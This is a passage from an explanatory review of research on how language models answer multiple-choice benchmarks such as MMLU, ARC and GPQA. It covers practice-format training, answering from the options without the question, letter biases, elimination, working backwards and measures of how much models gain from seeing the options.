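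If this is right, nearly nine tenths of the practice material consisted of English comprehension exercises for Chinese teenagers. Those exercises cannot have taught the older models much of the law, medicine or physics in MMLU, yet training on them closed a 7-point gap on that benchmark. This is also the closest these experiments come to testing the effect of test-preparation text directly, although the models were trained on it in concentrated form after pretraining rather than scattered through a web crawl.

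Crawlers can easily find text like this. Lai and colleagues collected 519,878 questions from three free Chinese websites, then removed duplicates, questions that depended on pictures, and questions without exactly four options. One site stored its answers as images, which the team had to convert to text with character-recognition software. A crawler that saved only the text of those pages would have collected the questions without the answers.

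Researchers used RACE to prepare models for other tests well before current models existed. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with General Reading Strategies* (2018) trained an early GPT model first on RACE and then on each target test, and the model beat the previous best results on four of six tests.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU, compared OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with UnifiedQA, which had 11 billion parameters but had trained on earlier question sets. UnifiedQA scored 48.9% and GPT-3 43.9%. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 26.0%, about chance. The team scored GPT-3 by letter but matched UnifiedQA's written answers to the closest option, so some of UnifiedQA's lead may have come from avoiding the letters.

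MMLU is partly test-preparation text. Students gathered its 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination. A model with many pages of such questions in its training data has been trained on material that closely resembles the test.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also split their models by language. At equal compute, those trained on both English and Chinese scored about 9 points higher on MMLU than the mainly English ones, but the gap fell to about 1 point after fine-tuning. The bilingual group includes InternLM, whose developers deliberately put exam questions in its training corpus. Chinese exam text may have contributed to the gap, but so may model age, since many of the bilingual models are also among the newer ones. The team ran this split only to check that the main result was robust.

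### How much practice a small model needs

In the equation above, c_e is the compute at which models begin to beat chance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tracked c_e as they fine-tuned the older models.

| Practice questions | Compute needed to beat chance on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

Practice with the multiple-choice format reduced the compute a model needed to answer with letters by a factor of about 23. Before practice, a model needed roughly as much compute as Pythia 6.9B, a research model with 6.9 billion parameters. Afterwards, the 410-million-parameter version was enough. This supports Lieberum and colleagues' suggestion that small models fail to answer with letters because they have seen too few examples.

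More recent small models have the same difficulty. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 12 languages, with an emphasis on Russian. It cites SmolLM2, another small model, which began to beat chance on lettered MMLU only after 6 trillion tokens of training, long after its cloze score had levelled off. The paper concludes that the main obstacle for such models is the format, not knowledge or reasoning.

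Gamayun's pretraining budget was about 2.5 trillion tokens, too few to assume that the model would learn to answer multiple-choice questions without targeted training. The team therefore used a larger model to write about 380,000 such questions, which made up roughly 16% of the instruction-tuning data. They varied the labels and punctuation, and sometimes had the answer repeat the option's text after its label. The questions were meant to teach only the format, so the team drew them all from documents that the model had already trained on. Earlier research suggested that introducing new facts at this late stage makes a model more likely to make things up.

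The Gamayun paper also compares base and instruction-tuned versions of other models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Instruction tuning noticeably raised scores on lettered MMLU questions for models with relatively short pretraining, such as the smallest Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. The two versions scored about the same when pretraining had exceeded 10 trillion tokens. A model can evidently learn the format at either stage, after which further training on it adds little.

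Skill with one multiple-choice layout does not transfer perfectly to others. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has ten options per question. Newer models outscored older ones on it by 3.6 points, and fine-tuning on mostly four-option questions reduced that lead only to 2.4 points. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed six wrong options from each question, leaving four, fine-tuning cut the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6. Practice with four options may therefore do little to help a model choose among ten.

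### Hidden knowledge or inflated scores

These results have two possible explanations. The first is that practice teaches a model the answer format, so its score better reflects the knowledge it already had. Two findings support this. Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter model scored 26% when graded on answer letters but 32% when graded on the text of the answers. The practice set also raised scores in subjects it barely covered.

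On the second reading, practice inflates the score, though this largely depends on what the score is meant to show. The newer models' 7.3-point lead nearly disappears under cloze scoring, so it is not a sign that they learned more from the same compute. Uneven practice also distorts rankings. After every model had the same practice, the 56 models moved by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU, and one moved by 16. Pythia had looked useless at every size before this practice, but afterwards it improved with compute at much the same rate as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

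If a model hasn't practised the multiple-choice format, its score when answering by letter understates its knowledge. Practice corrects this, but comparisons are distorted when some models have practised and others haven't. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore recommend giving every model the same practice before a comparison, and don't propose banning it. They liken practice to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers could not sensibly forbid.

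Scores remain somewhat inflated even when every model has practised the format, because models can guess some answers correctly on a four-option test. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, gave ten models the original MMLU and two versions with the options reordered. They counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right in both the original and the reordered version. All ten models scored lower under this rule. The best, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and an instruction-tuned Gemma with 7 billion fell from 51.7% to 38.0%.

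Guessing alone would produce most of that drop. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score k + (1 − k)/4 on the original test, but only k + (1 − k)/16 when it has to answer each question correctly twice. For the Llama model, this predicts a fall to 75.4%, almost exactly its actual score. For Gemma it predicts 39.6%, so less than two points of the drop could come from a real dependence on the order of the options. Falcon 40B fell the most, from 54.7% to 39.8%, compared with the 43.4% that guessing predicts. The shuffled scores are therefore poor evidence that these models had merely learned the layout of MMLU.

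Practice questions contain wrong answers as well as right ones, which is a harder problem for the first reading. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), the base model Mistral-7B scored 60.0% on the harder part of ARC. Training on right answers raised this to 66.3%, and a method that also trained on wrong answers raised it to 81.2%. On HellaSwag, the scores were 83.2%, 84.7% and 96.3%. The wrong answers may have improved the model's understanding of the subject, as a list of common mistakes can for a student. They may also have taught it what wrong options tend to look like, which can help a model choose the right answer without understanding the question or even seeing it.

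## Guessing the answer from cues in the options

Deleting the question is the simplest way to test whether a model can use cues in the options. A model given only the four options should score about 25% by chance, and anything above that comes from the options.

### How options give the answer away

Here is an invented set of options without its question:

> A. It always lowers the price.
> B. It lowers the price unless one supplier controls the market.
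> C. It never affects the price.
> D. Raising of the price.

Someone who knows no economics would probably choose B. It is the longest option, and test writers add conditions to the right answer until nobody can dispute it but rarely take as much care with distractors. A single exception would make A or C false. D doesn't match the grammar of the others, which suggests the writer added it in a hurry.

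An option's position can also hint at the answer. When numerical options run from smallest to largest, a question writer who wants plausible wrong answers both above and below the right one will put the right one in the middle. A familiar option is also more likely to be right if question writers tend to ask about things that people often write about.

Other cues appear only when a test-taker compares the options. Suppose they are 3x², 3x, −3x² and 3y². If the writer made each distractor by changing one feature of the right answer, the right answer will have the most in common with the other options, which makes 3x² the best guess. Some SAT candidates learn this as a rule. Under another rule, from a well-known Chinese rhyme, test-takers choose the shortest option when the other three are long and the longest when the other three are short.

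The length rule works on some tests for AI models. *Item Writing Flaws Contaminated One of the Most Widely Used AI Datasets*, a blog post from QuestionWell, which sells question-writing software, reports a researcher's finding that always choosing the longest option clearly beat chance in every subject of a popular benchmark. In mathematics, physics and chemistry, choosing the answers with a stray space before them scored twice as high as random guessing.

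Whether models follow these rules is mostly untested. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) covers preferences among answer letters but leaves option length, runs of the same letter and unusual numbers to later work. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) reports a length check for one model, DeepSeek-V3, which chose options that were not significantly longer or shorter than the others. This is evidence against a simple preference for long answers, but the check could miss the Chinese rule, which sometimes picks the longest option and sometimes the shortest, because the differences could cancel out. Nobody appears to have tested models for that rule or for the shared-features rule.

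### Scores without the question

The first detailed measurements on large language models date from 2024 and cover models that are now several generations old. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested Llama 2, Falcon, Mixtral and the much smaller Phi-2 on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag with the questions removed. Each prompt gave 5 to 25 examples of options with the correct letter, then a new set of options to answer. They compared the results with a baseline of always choosing the letter that was most often correct.

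Options-only accuracy was significantly above the baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The highest score was Llama 2's 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline. Larger models generally did better.

People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote its distractors, so a model can pick the option that seems human-written. To see how much of this cue lay in the dataset, the team trained T5, an older and smaller model, on options without questions. T5 reached 72.1% on HellaSwag, more than Llama 2, but stayed close to the baseline on ARC. The HellaSwag cue therefore comes from how researchers built the test, and a model can learn it from the test's own training set. On ARC, the larger models were probably using knowledge from pretraining, although T5 may have had too few ARC examples to learn from.

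Balepur's team also tested whether the cue was in individual options or in the set as a whole. They showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. If a model accepted several options, including the right one, its score for that question was the probability of picking the right one from among them at random. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they were comparing options, as someone applying the shared-features rule would. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 scored higher when shown one option at a time, as one would expect if the cue is the style of each sentence.

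### Memory or reconstruction

A model could also score well without seeing the question if it had memorised the test. To check this, Balepur and colleagues kept the question and made the options useless. In one version all four options repeated the right answer, in another they were blank, and in a third there were none. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Accuracy rose slightly above the baseline only once, so memory of the letters does not explain the options-only scores. The check would miss a model that had trained on the same questions with the options in a different order.

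The team then tested whether models could work out the missing question. The options for one ARC question were a glass bottle, a metal can, a plastic bottle and an apple core. Mixtral guessed that the question was which item is most likely to be biodegradable, when it was actually which would decay fastest. Once a model has guessed a question this close to the original, it can answer from ordinary knowledge.

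Each model wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as showing it the options alone. In 11 of 12 cases it beat a control in which the model received an unrelated question, so the guessed questions carried useful information. The researchers also read a sample of Llama 2's guessed questions on ARC. Among 43 cases where the model chose the right answer and its question was answerable, 42% of the questions matched the original in meaning, and none matched it word for word. When the model chose a wrong answer, its question never matched.

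A further sample of 100 guessed questions shows how much reconstruction could contribute. Of these, 28 matched the original question, 57 were different but answerable, and 15 were unanswerable. A person with access to Google answered them and scored 100% on the matches, 29.3% on the different but answerable questions, and 0% on the unanswerable ones, or about 45% overall (0.28 + 0.57 × 0.293). Nearly all the advantage over chance came from the 28 matches.

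This doesn't prove that models reconstruct the question without being prompted to. The two methods agreed only moderately on which items they got right, with an average Cohen's κ of 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Balepur's team concluded that reconstruction explains part of the options-only accuracy and that shallower cues may explain the rest.

Exam text could teach this skill, because thousands of worked items show which questions go with which sets of options. But a model that has learned about recycling from news articles could also guess what a bottle, a can and an apple core have in common. The experiments cannot separate these sources because none varied the amount of exam text in pretraining.

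### Newer models

More recent models still score well without the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. All scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Unlike the models in the 2024 study, these had no solved examples to imitate.

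Writing out a chain of thought significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and test when the question was present, but in only 15 of 36 when models saw just the answer options. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its options-only accuracy only slightly more.

On SuperGPQA, when three of the weaker models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R) answered immediately, they scored about the same with and without the question, so their normal scores on that test could come largely from the options. The difference between the two scores grew when the models reasoned before answering.

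The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they chose. The researchers sorted 180 ARC examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model by strategy. The strategies included recalling facts about the options, ruling out false ones, looking for patterns and guessing the question. Some examples relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, which resembles the folk rule about unusual numbers. Shallow cues were more common in failures than in successes.

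When a model guessed the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it answered incorrectly. The 83% is not directly comparable with the 42% from 2024, because the newer models guessed a question only when they chose to. Both tests have been online for years, so some of these guesses could be partial memories. The reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer either, although it passed three standard checks, including one for whether it mentioned cues the researchers had planted.

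One item shows how fragile a shallow cue can be. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and the hidden question asked which would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini chose the engine, the right answer, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini switched to the glass bottle, which was wrong.

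*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used this distinction to audit 12 benchmarks. Its program flags an item as flawed if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve it by majority vote without seeing the question, and the question they infer differs from the real one. Items they solve by inferring the real question aren't flagged. GPT-5 judged whether the inferred and real questions matched, and agreed with human annotators 82% of the time.

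The program flagged 21% of the items in one benchmark. Flaws of all kinds, including badly written questions, were more common in benchmarks written by crowdworkers or models than in those taken from student exams. For example, MMLU-Pro contains distractors written by a language model, and the audit found that some were implausible and others were also correct answers. Real past papers may therefore be a weaker source of shallow cues than the synthetic questions developers now add to training.

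### Options that people write about more

Zotos and colleagues measured the cue they found in Wikipedia without having a language model answer any questions. Their program compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and retrieved five passages for each question. If three of the five passages matched one option best, that option's prevalence was 0.6.

Three of their four question sets came from university exams that had never been public. The fourth, SciQ, is a public set of science questions written by crowdworkers, who could use distractors that a small program suggested. The team also had several models write new distractors for the same correct answers. The table shows how often the most prevalent option was correct.

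| Question set | Chance | Original distractors | Distractors by Qwen3-80B | Distractors by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsychology, three options | 33.3% | 34.2% | 42.0% | 33.2% |
| Biopsychology, four options | 25.0% | 30.9% | 38.5% | 25.9% |
| Immunopharmacology | 25.0% | 27.4% | 24.5% | 26.2% |
| SciQ | 25.0% | 34.0% | 39.0% | 19.4% |

The 9-point gain applies only to SciQ. On the university exams, the gain ranged from 0.9 to 5.9 points, and the 2.4-point gain in immunopharmacology could easily be due to chance, since that exam had only 489 questions. On SciQ, always choosing the most prevalent option gained 14 points when Qwen wrote the distractors but lost 5.6 when GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, wrote them. A model trained on synthetic questions could therefore learn to favour prevalent options or to avoid them, depending on which model wrote the questions.

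Right answers were also more prevalent than wrong ones in textbooks, but not consistently in BEIR, a mixed collection that includes news articles and forum threads. This suggests that the cue comes from factual reference writing rather than from word frequency alone.

Students don't seem to benefit from prevalence as a cue. Prevalence measured without the question did not predict how many students had answered an item correctly. In a separate experiment, 106 people saw only the options and chose the term they thought most people would recognise. They tended to favour the less prevalent terms slightly.

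Zotos and colleagues did not test whether language models use prevalence when they answer. A simple rule could gain those 9 points, but a model might gain less or nothing.

### Preferences among letters

A model that cannot identify the right option may still favour a particular letter. Moore and colleagues measured this by giving five models a prompt with no question, in which every option was just the word "choice". They tried all 24 orders of the letters and averaged the results. All five models strongly preferred A.

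They then rearranged MMLU in four ways. In the first version the right answer was never A, in the second it was never B, and so on. A model that always guesses A would score zero on the first version and about 33% on the others.

| Model | Never A | Never B | Never C | Never D | Estimated share of guesses on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.7% | 33.6% | 33.3% | 32.4% | 98% |
| Llama 2 | 31.4% | 39.8% | 34.6% | 41.7% | 45% |
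| Llama 3 | 56.0% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 62.9% | 39% |
| Mistral | 27.3% | 44.5% | 46.8% | 51.2% | 84% |
| SOLAR | 50.3% | 62.5% | 60.8% | 59.4% | 68% |

The last column is an estimate calculated from the other four. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and, when it guesses, picks letter X with probability p. Its accuracy on the version where X is never right is then

k + (1 − k)(1 − p)/3

because a guess on any other letter is right one time in three. The four accuracies add up to 3k + 1, which gives k and then p for each letter. For Mistral, k is 0.23 and p for A is 0.84. This is only a rough model, and for Mistral it gives a slightly negative probability for D.

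A preference for one letter does not raise a model's score on a test that uses each letter equally often. On the original MMLU, a preference for A would lower the score slightly, because A is the least common right answer, at 23.1% on average across subjects, while D is the most common at 27.0%. Letter preferences mainly distort comparisons, since two models with the same knowledge can get different scores when one model's preferred letter is the right answer more often.

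The preference for A is also weak evidence that the models learned from exam text. Test coaches usually advise guessing B or C, and if the models had learned from thousands of answer keys that middle options are correct more often, they should favor those letters too. The preference more likely comes from ordinary writing, where every lettered list has an A and many stop before D. It also depends on the wording of the prompt. When the team instead compared how probable the word "best" was after each letter, Llama 3 did worst on the version where C was never correct, rather than the one where A was never correct.

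All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and none has much more than 10 billion parameters. Moore and colleagues warn that the preference may not hold for larger models or when prompts include solved examples.

Models might also use the order of the options. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 95% of MMLU's questions list their options in a logical order, such as ascending numbers. Shuffling destroys that order, and it lowered accuracy most in problem-solving subjects. Gemma answered 38.9% of those questions correctly in their original order, and 22.2% correctly both before and after shuffling. The guessing formula from the previous section predicts 23.6% for the second figure, so there is little sign that Gemma had relied on the order.

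### An invented gland

In all these tests, a model may have learned the subject in training, so an apparent guess could rest on real knowledge. Griot and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing an organ, the "Glianorex". A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from it in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The same models then translated the resulting 488 English questions into French.

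The tested models averaged 63.8% without having read the textbooks. Two physicians who had recently taken a part of the licensing exam each scored 27% on a sample of 100 English questions, about what random guessing would give. They said the invented terms forced them to guess.

The gap shows that a high score on a medical test does not require knowledge of the facts it asks about. It is less clear what the models used instead. One question describes a night-shift worker who eats badly and drinks. The right answer includes a supplement, exercise, giving up alcohol, more regular sleep and stress management, while two of the distractors propose surgery and a transplant. Both ordinary medical sense and the length rule favour the right answer, which is by far the longest option. The physicians had medical sense and plenty of exam experience, yet did no better than chance over their whole sample.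 Either the models used cues that people tend to miss, or the physicians gave up on questions they could have partly worked out. Two physicians are too few to decide between these explanations.

Language models also wrote all the questions, so other models may be able to identify right answers from machine-written phrasing. GPT-4 Turbo did no better on its own English questions (65%) than on Claude's (69%). The two models could still phrase right answers in similar ways, and the study had no human-written questions for comparison.

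To measure how much of DeepSeek-V3's score came from the options alone, Griot and colleagues removed the question. The score fell from 70.1% to 46.5%, so the model could get about 21 of its 45 points above chance without the question. The rest required the question, perhaps because its wording matched one option better than the others.

When the team asked DeepSeek to reason step by step, its reasoning sometimes included exam tactics. It favoured highly specific answers because these "are often correct" in exams, and chose one option partly because it looked like something an exam writer would write. The model had evidently learned such rules from text about tests. Its score was almost the same with step-by-step reasoning (70.3%) as without it (70.1%), so spelling out the tactics barely helped.

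The study also includes a small test of exam-style training. Meerkat is a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that its developers trained further on multiple-choice medical questions alone. On the English Glianorex questions, it scored 66% on GPT-4 Turbo's set and 57% on Claude's, compared with 59% and 54% for the original Mistral. None of this training covered the invented organ, so a gain would suggest better test-taking or a better sense of what is medically plausible. But the gain averages only about 5 points, and each model's score has a margin of error of about 4. In French, Meerkat did no better than Mistral on Claude's questions and scored 7 points lower on GPT-4 Turbo's. General tactics such as ruling out extreme options should work in both languages, so any benefit probably depended on English wording, unless the extra training also weakened the model's French.

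## Elimination and working backwards from the options

Exam coaches also teach two ways of using the options together with the question. In elimination, a test-taker strikes out options that cannot be right and chooses from the rest. In working backwards, the test-taker substitutes each option into the problem and keeps the one that fits. Both work on this invented question:

> If x is positive and x² − 5x = 14, what is x?
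> A. 2  B. 5  C. 7  D. 14

The textbook method is to rewrite the equation as x² − 5x − 14 = 0, factorise it into (x − 7)(x + 2) = 0, and reject the negative solution, −2. To eliminate options, a test-taker could write the left side of the original equation as x(x − 5). For positive x, this is positive only if x is greater than 5, which rules out A and B. D gives 14 × 9 = 126, which is too large, so the answer is C. Working backwards takes only arithmetic, since substituting 2 gives −6, 5 gives 0 and 7 gives 14.

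All three methods arrive at C, but only the textbook method would work without the options. Partial elimination also helps, since someone who rules out A and B and then guesses has a 50% chance of being right instead of 25%.

### Striking out wrong options

In *PoE*, Ma and Du (2023) had a language model answer multiple-choice questions by elimination. The model scores every option, then their program masks those that score below average, and the model chooses from the rest. With Google's 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model, this raised accuracy on five of eight tasks and lowered it slightly on the other three, compared with a single choice from the full list. The largest gains were 13.8 points on logical deduction and 12 points on questions about combining concepts.

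On eight further tasks, the method raised accuracy by 6.8 to 18.8 points on the four that relied on logic and lowered it by 2.3 to 6.2 points on the four that relied on common sense or social understanding. Ma and Du suggest that logic is a general skill, while the other tasks need specific facts that a model may lack. The pattern varied across models, however, and accuracy on the concept questions fell by 12.8 points when ChatGPT made the final choice.

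In this method, a program strikes out the options, and the model never has to explain why an option is wrong. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, tested whether models could identify the wrong option in questions cut down to two options. Naming the wrong option also identifies the right one, so a consistent model should do equally well at naming either one. GPT-3.5 and several sizes of Llama 2 and Falcon all did worse when they had to name the wrong option, on each of the four question sets, with or without written reasoning. The smaller models often scored below 50%, and the gap between the two tasks was narrower for larger models.

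The researchers speculate that pretraining data contain many explanations of why an answer is right and far fewer of why an option is wrong. If so, models would learn elimination poorly from exam text, but the researchers did not test this, and many worked explanations do discuss the distractors. The task was also unnatural because the solved examples in the prompt gave reasons against one option without discussing the other, whereas exam candidates usually compare them. In the failed answers the researchers read, the models often argued that their chosen option was right, as if they had misread the instruction.

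The best recent models no longer have much trouble with elimination. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) reports how 31 models did when they had to list every option they considered wrong. A model's score on each question was the fraction of wrong options it eliminated, or zero if it eliminated the right answer. A model that eliminates everything except its preferred answer scores the same as its ordinary accuracy, but one that uses partial knowledge well can score higher. If it has correctly narrowed four options to two, guessing between them scores 1/2 on average, while eliminating only the two it has ruled out guarantees 2/3.

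On MMLU, Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.5% when it picked the right answer and 93.4% when it eliminated wrong options, and GPT-5 scored 93.8% and 92.5%. Older and weaker models lost much more. Command R+, for example, fell from 75.1% to 60.7%. On the easier ARC questions, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 88.5% to 14.2%, largely because Llama models tend not to eliminate any options. That model also scored zero when it had to give a probability for each option, so it may just have trouble with unusual answer formats.

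### Substituting each option

The clearest examples of working backwards come from economics. In *STEER-ME*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on microeconomics problems. In one, a leather wallet maker must decide how much capital to add, given a production function, uncertain prices and a cost that rises with the square of the investment. The options are 0.44, 0.14, 1.1 and 0.09.

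An economics student would differentiate the profit function and find that its slope is zero at about 0.44. GPT-4o wrote out the profit function, evaluated it for each option and chose the highest result. The four options give profits of about 7.10, 7.01, 6.64 and 6.97, so comparing them identifies the best option without calculus. Raman and colleagues checked a sample of correct answers to profit-maximisation questions from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models had used this shortcut in every one.

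Even with the shortcut, the models did poorly on these questions. GPT-4o scored 33.2% when it could see the options while reasoning and 27.1%, about two points above chance, when it saw them only afterwards. When models had to write their own answers, none scored above 10%.

In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) built a kind of backwards reasoning into training. They trained models to predict text from right to left, then scored each answer option by how probable it made the question. These models beat ordinary ones trained on the same text on four of 11 tests and did worse on the other seven. With 8 billion parameters, the backwards model scored 3.4 points higher than the ordinary one on the science test OpenBookQA but more than 22 points lower on HellaSwag.

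### Options before or after the reasoning

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) made the most thorough attempt to measure what models gain from seeing the options. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, the graduate science test GPQA, and tests of mathematics and code. Some were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which are trained to write out a chain of thought before answering. The main conditions differed in what a model saw and when.

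| What the model sees | What it does |
|---|---|
| The question only | Reasons, then writes its own answer |
| The question and options together | Reasons, then picks a letter |
| The question, then the options after reasoning | Picks a letter immediately |
| The question, then the options after reasoning | Reasons again, then picks a letter |
| The options only | Reasons, then picks a letter |

Each condition with options also had a version in which "No other option is correct" replaced one of the options. Reasoning models generally cannot pick a letter immediately, so most of them did only the version with a second round of reasoning. Qwen3 models could do that version and, with reasoning switched off, the one that required an immediate answer.

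To compare the first two conditions fairly, the team had to allow for guessing. They defined a measure of "exploitation":

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k

A_MC is the model's accuracy when it sees the options, A_FT is its accuracy when it writes its own answer, and k is the number of options. E is the amount by which A_MC exceeds A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k, the score the model would get by answering the questions it knows and guessing randomly on the rest.

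Suppose a model scores 0.90 with four options and 0.60 without them. Then E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20. Out of every 100 questions, the model answers 60 correctly without the options. Guessing randomly on the other 40 would add 10 correct answers, for a total of 70. The remaining 20 correct answers must have come from something else that the options made possible.

Partial knowledge is enough to raise E. If it let the model rule out two options on each of those 40 questions, the model would get half of them right and score 0.80, so E would be 0.10. E therefore reflects both sound elimination and shallower tricks.

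Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the difference was even larger for reasoning models. Reasoning models generally had the highest values of E. Among them, the highest values mostly belonged to models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, partly because nearly all reasoning models scored above 90% with the options, which left little room for improvement in models that did well without them. For example, o3 scored 77.3% without options. On four-option questions, guessing on the rest would raise that to 83%, so its E could not exceed 0.17 even with a perfect score.

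A model might also choose the option nearest to its own slightly wrong answer. Raman and colleagues looked at questions that a reasoning model got right with options and wrong without them. In about 23% of these, the right option was nearest to the model's written answer, so near misses explain only a minority of the extra correct answers for reasoning models. Among other models, the share ranged from 18% for one Qwen2.5 model to 86% for a Gemma 3 model.

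Some of the gain came from the options alone. When the team hid the question, every reasoning model beat every non-reasoning model, and the best, Qwen3 32B, scored 13 points above chance. The team subtracted this options-only advantage to isolate tactics that need both the question and the options, such as working backwards. They compared each model with the same model reasoning before it saw the options, which they marked right if either its written answer or the letter it chose was correct. All but one of the models the team could test this way still did better when shown the options from the start. The effect was larger for Qwen3 models than for any non-reasoning model.

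The none-of-the-above conditions support this reading. "No other option is correct" was the right answer to one question in k, so always choosing it would score no better than chance. Reasoning models that first worked on the question without seeing the options scored 2 to 15 points lower when this statement was included than when all the options were ordinary. Working backwards requires the actual answer to be in the list, and on some of these questions it was missing. One DeepSeek model chose the statement in 58% of the cases where it was right and 6% of those where it was wrong, so it did not simply favor the statement regardless of the question.

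Without the question, reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time and other models 30%, although it was right 25% of the time. The reasoning models often wrote that the item was a trick question and that "none of the above" is a common answer to trick questions. They presumably learned this folklore from text about exams. It helped them little here, and their lead over non-reasoning models shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3 once "none of the above" was among the options.

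### Guessing, grading and unclear questions

A positive E could also come from the way researchers grade written answers. The published grading code of Raman and colleagues marks 0.439 wrong if the answer key says 0.44, although the model would have had no trouble choosing 0.44 from a list. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) warns of a similar problem with wording in video questions, where a system can identify the right event and still lose credit for describing it differently from the option's author.

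*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested the grading explanation on newer models, using 670 atmospheric science problems with four options each. In one condition the models picked an option, and in the other they wrote a program to calculate the answer without seeing the options. The table uses the most lenient grading, which accepts any calculated answer within 20% of the key. The last column converts the results to E.

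| Model | With options | Calculated | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 94.5% | 61.9% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 53.0% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 45.8% | 0.29 |

Lenient grading therefore did not remove the gap. Faulty answer keys explained some of it, because a model can pick the option nearest to a wrong key but is unlikely to calculate the same wrong number. After the team removed the problems with suspect keys, the gap across six models corresponded to an E of about 0.09 to 0.20. Having to write code could also lower the scores for calculated answers, but on another problem set the stronger models did about as well with code as without it.

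In the responses, models often calculated the same wrong value in both conditions and chose the option closest to it. In the clearest cases, they wrote that their value was not among the options and chose one anyway.

On other tests, guessing explains much more of the gain from seeing the options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 11 models on the same GPQA questions with and without options, using a panel of AI judges to grade the written answers. Mean accuracy fell from 66% to 51% without the options. A model that knows 51% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 63% with options, so E, the gain that guessing doesn't explain, is only 0.03. For the best score, which fell from 91% to 77%, E is 0.08.

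*From Small to Large* (2026) reports a larger drop on medical exams, where withholding the options reduced accuracy by an average of 31.3 points across 12 models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna. Guessing cannot explain the whole drop, because guessing among four options adds at most 25 points, even for a model that knows nothing. The paper suggests that models trained on medical data rely more on the options than general models do. If much of that data consists of exam questions, training on it may teach models to rely on the options as well as teaching them medicine.

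Options also clarify what a question is asking. "What is the best next step for this patient?" may have several defensible answers until the options narrow them down. Options also show what units to use and how precise to be. Raman and colleagues removed questions containing phrases such as "which of the following", but a filter like that will miss questions that depend on the options in less obvious ways.

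One way around this problem is to keep the options visible while making elimination harder. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pooled the options from groups of questions about the same passage or topic. With five four-option questions, the model has to match each question to one of 20 options. It can still see what form an answer should take, but ruling out three distractors no longer leaves only the correct answer. The researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the "elimination credit".

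On QuALITY, a test of long-passage reading, this credit was 0.03 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.24 for the older Qwen2.5-7B. Part of it comes from guessing, because the longer list cuts the chance that a blind guess is right from one in four to one in 20. By the same guessing formula, this difference accounts for about 0.08 of Qwen's credit and 0.01 of Gemini's. When the team filled the longer list with answers from unrelated passages, every text model did at least as well as on the original questions, so the length alone was not the problem.

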